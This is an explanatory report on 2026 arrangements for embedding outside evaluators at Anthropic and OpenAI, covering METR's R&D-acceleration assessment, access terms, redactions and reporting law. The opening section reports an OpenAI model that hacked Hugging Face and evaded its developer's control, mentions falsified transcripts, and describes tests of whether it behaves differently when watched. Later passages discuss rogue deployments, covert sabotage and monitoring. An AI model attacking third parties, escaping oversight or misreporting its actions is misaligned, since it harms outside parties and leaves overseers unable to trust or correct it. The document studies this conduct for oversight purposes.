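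OpenAI had a good reason to shut down a model that had just attacked another company, but it said it had encrypted the model rather than deleted it, so investigators could in principle still test it in a secure setting. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests experiments they could run. In one, investigators would tell the model that OpenAI's researchers were watching closely. If it then misbehaved less, this would be evidence that it knew the researchers would object. In another, they would put the model in charge of beds at a simulated hospital to see how far it would go to meet a target. Investigators cannot learn these things from transcripts of the July attack, which show only what the agents did in the circumstances they met.

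METR called the inquiry an "excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing data. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. Both views have merit, since OpenAI gave METR far more evidence than outsiders usually get but could have stopped doing so at any time. METR has since gained longer and deeper access at Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to admit four outside assessors.

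### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes three kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
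- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The break-in injured nobody, so it could have qualified only as a catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The damage was far below these thresholds, although the definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which fairly describes what happened. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the law's definition also concerns behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents were taking part in one.

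According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every strange test result, but it also excludes incidents that harm nobody but are serious warnings. The exception for evaluations makes little sense once a test has harmed a company that had no part in it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, said that leaving out incidents like this one had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Next Web reports that Europe may have a similar gap, because its reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in.

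A broader definition would have required OpenAI to tell the state about a break-in that it disclosed anyway, but it would not by itself have given investigators the research model or its training data.

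## METR inside Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. Unlike an auditor limited to queries, they can examine training records, internal tests and models that the public never uses, and ask employees to explain what they find. But the company chooses whom to admit, and it can remove evidence from what the evaluators publish.

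### From reviewing documents to working on site

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety reports began with documents. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests. METR also asked questions in writing and in interviews, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

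METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticisms. METR still thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though it considered this unlikely.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them relatively small and justified on balance. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power used to train Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

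In a later review, in March 2026, METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was public, so METR's private access had not settled the question by itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research and development. It published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match the update.

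METR (2025) announced that it also planned to assess companies as a whole periodically and combine the results into assessments of the entire industry. The first product was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed).

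Because opportunity depends on how a company monitors its agents, METR used information from the companies and findings from an embedded red-teaming exercise, in which testers inside a company tried to defeat its safeguards. METR also designed the assessment to be independent of public releases, so a future edition could cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

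Even so, METR's ordinary evaluations continued on the same terms as before. Its September report on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also query the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. METR drafted the summary without payment, and Anthropic could then review and edit it.

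Anthropic had even more control over a review of another part of its August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers cannot tell from published reviews how often companies have used such a veto.

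### The promises of September 2026

In September, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

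Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker commitment than Altman's, because a company could meet it by giving an evaluator a week of queries, as companies had already been doing for years.

On September 18, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, along with staff of METR and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets out five conditions:

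1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
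4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Most of these conditions concern what happens after an evaluator finds something. The history of vetoes and private contracts suggests that an evaluator can have excellent access and still be unable to tell the public anything.

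### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR staff access to its internal tools and systems. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that they can use the tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

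A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability. OpenAI gave each assessor its own subject and a limited set of materials.

| Evaluator | Main subject | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | In its first assessment, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal tools and data, and staff for interviews |
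| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and earlier versions of them, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
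| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety documents |

The time available also varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week period for its staff, starting in early December. METR spent eleven weeks on its first assessment at Anthropic. All three periods are much longer than the few days or weeks evaluators usually got with a finished model.

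OpenAI makes the final decision on each assessor's scope. It chose the training run that METR will study, though METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce can request more access as it learns what it needs, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

METR's assignment at OpenAI may be the most promising of the four. If the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) work as written, METR can query the model and study its training. It could do neither for the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

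Money is less of a problem than it might seem, at least for the non-profits, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both AI companies cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who will work on site, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

Both companies' programmes are voluntary, so evaluators depend on the companies' continued goodwill. Transluce's published terms include no rule on who may end the pilot early. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

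### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the Accord but has not kept Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible evaluators and valuable subjects without anyone forcing it to.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. They also had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

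Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, an employee who knew about the falsified transcripts could have told METR on the first day, but might have hesitated if the company had to be involved.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that they have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally.

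These statements matter a great deal under Apollo Research's terms. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though readers may not learn what information is missing.

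Under the present rule, OpenAI can keep an engineer's true and important statement out of the report if no accessible record supports it. Requiring confirmation has a reasonable basis, since an engineer may be mistaken or describe a system that someone else runs, but evaluators could deal with this by labelling such evidence as unconfirmed.

Transluce faces stricter limits on publication. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If a similar rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not have told the public about the main model in the attack.

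Transluce will give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring the committee disputes about access and redactions. This lets the evaluators bypass managers who dislike a finding, but it does not help outsiders judge whether the committee responds well.

### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

METR published its first results from Anthropic on November 5. It studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research, which could eventually let models build more powerful successors with little human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. One fear is that capabilities would then advance faster than people could test or control them.

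According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. Someone querying Claude from outside could have measured what the model can do, but not how many people or how much computing power it took to improve it.

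METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}} \approx 1.9$$

At this rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. When METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

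Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading.

From this and its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks and said it would not be surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate is therefore better evidence that progress has sped up than that its rate has exactly doubled.

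METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase above the old rate, a doubling breaks down as follows:

$$2 = 1 + 0.8 + 0.2$$

The 1 is the old rate, 0.8 is AI's contribution, and 0.2 comes from other causes. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

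### What Anthropic had told the public

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2 overall.

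Using figures from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought that describing the result as about two would have been more informative than describing it as below two. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. Both facts would have mattered to anyone deciding how worried to be.

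METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could have found the difference between the public and private reports without an office at Anthropic, since it had read unredacted risk reports before. Here, permission to publish mattered more than the extra access. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison as non-public information, and deserves some credit for allowing its publication.

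### The missing evidence

Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it had the right to redact any non-public information, including evidence behind those conclusions. Several news reports, including Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), emphasised that Anthropic had no veto over the conclusions.

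METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. A year earlier, the redactions to Anthropic's sabotage report had been small. The difference in subject probably explains much of the change. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is also valuable to competitors trying to do the same, whereas much of the evidence about sabotage concerns how a model behaves.

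Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason and partly a safety one, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot separate the two motives without seeing the redacted evidence.

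The terms limited the damage from redactions by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says this table and other notes in the report cover every redaction important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

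The table shows which parts of the argument rest on trust. Readers can test some of the other parts with public information. Anyone can plot published benchmark scores for released models and look for a change in pace around October 2025, though the plot would leave out Anthropic's internal models. If the pace has doubled, future releases should also improve faster than the old trend predicts. This second check will take time, and it will work less well if Anthropic doesn't release its best models.

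Readers cannot check how METR interpreted the hidden evidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same records. The redactions would matter less if they hid only a single number that METR had to report accurately.

Two of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would help here. If Anthropic let a second organisation examine the same evidence and report whether it agreed, readers would not have to rely on METR's judgement alone. If redactions expired, Anthropic could publish the evidence once competitors had little to gain from it. The current right to redact "any non-public information" is broader than the Forum's list of permitted reasons, as is OpenAI's right to request redactions from Transluce.

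Apollo Research negotiated a useful restriction on what OpenAI can ask it to remove. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A company could still call an embarrassing fact confidential, often correctly, since most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential.

NPR reported that the assessment, despite its redactions, had raised concern about how close companies were to recursive self-improvement, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. Politicians who respond will have to decide how much weight to give the assessment's conclusion when they have probably not seen the strongest evidence for it.

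### Does access produce good evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make sure that embedded evaluations produce useful results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

METR's assessment supports this criticism. After eleven weeks of access to internal data, METR still could not say whether Anthropic was moving 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. More access might not have narrowed the range by much, because there is no settled method for measuring how much AI contributes to research.

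But evaluators with inside access can check some facts with very little interpretation, such as whether a monitoring system covered all of a company's agents or whether a public report matches the private one. Embedded evaluators may be most valuable for simple questions like these, which a company can easily answer but outsiders cannot. Their conclusions about overall risk will still depend partly on judgement.

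### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

An evaluator who works in a company's offices, uses its computers and needs its permission to return has reasons to be polite, as METR acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, because access is valuable to an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It works with the consultancy Accenture as well as with non-profits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that slowed adoption could hurt its other work.

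Accenture knows how large organisations use AI, which METR may not, and the size of the investment could help with the shortage of qualified auditors. But the Forum's first condition excludes evaluators that do other significant business with the AI company. To reassure outsiders, Accenture and Anthropic would have to disclose what other business they do together. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

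Among OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire is the doubtful case. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the work is closer to technical help than to an audit. It may well make OpenAI's models safer while the public learns little about how safe they are.

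Funding that companies do not control would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, and a legal right of access would reduce the pressure to be invited back. Neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI arrangement provides these yet. Until one does, the most useful safeguard may be the evaluators' right to describe the terms of their work. Apollo Research considers its agreement with OpenAI on this point essential, and METR and Transluce have similar rights. Such rights at least let readers learn which questions an evaluator could not answer and, in some cases, who prevented it from answering.

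The choice of subjects also limits what these programmes can find. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce will look at tests for manipulation, but none of the four assessors is assigned to study how months of conversation affect ChatGPT's users.

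An embedded evaluator would be well placed to study harm that builds up through use, because the company holds the conversations. But the Forum's demand for access excludes sensitive customer data. This protects people's privacy, but evaluators will need a secure way to study at least some of these records to find such harm.
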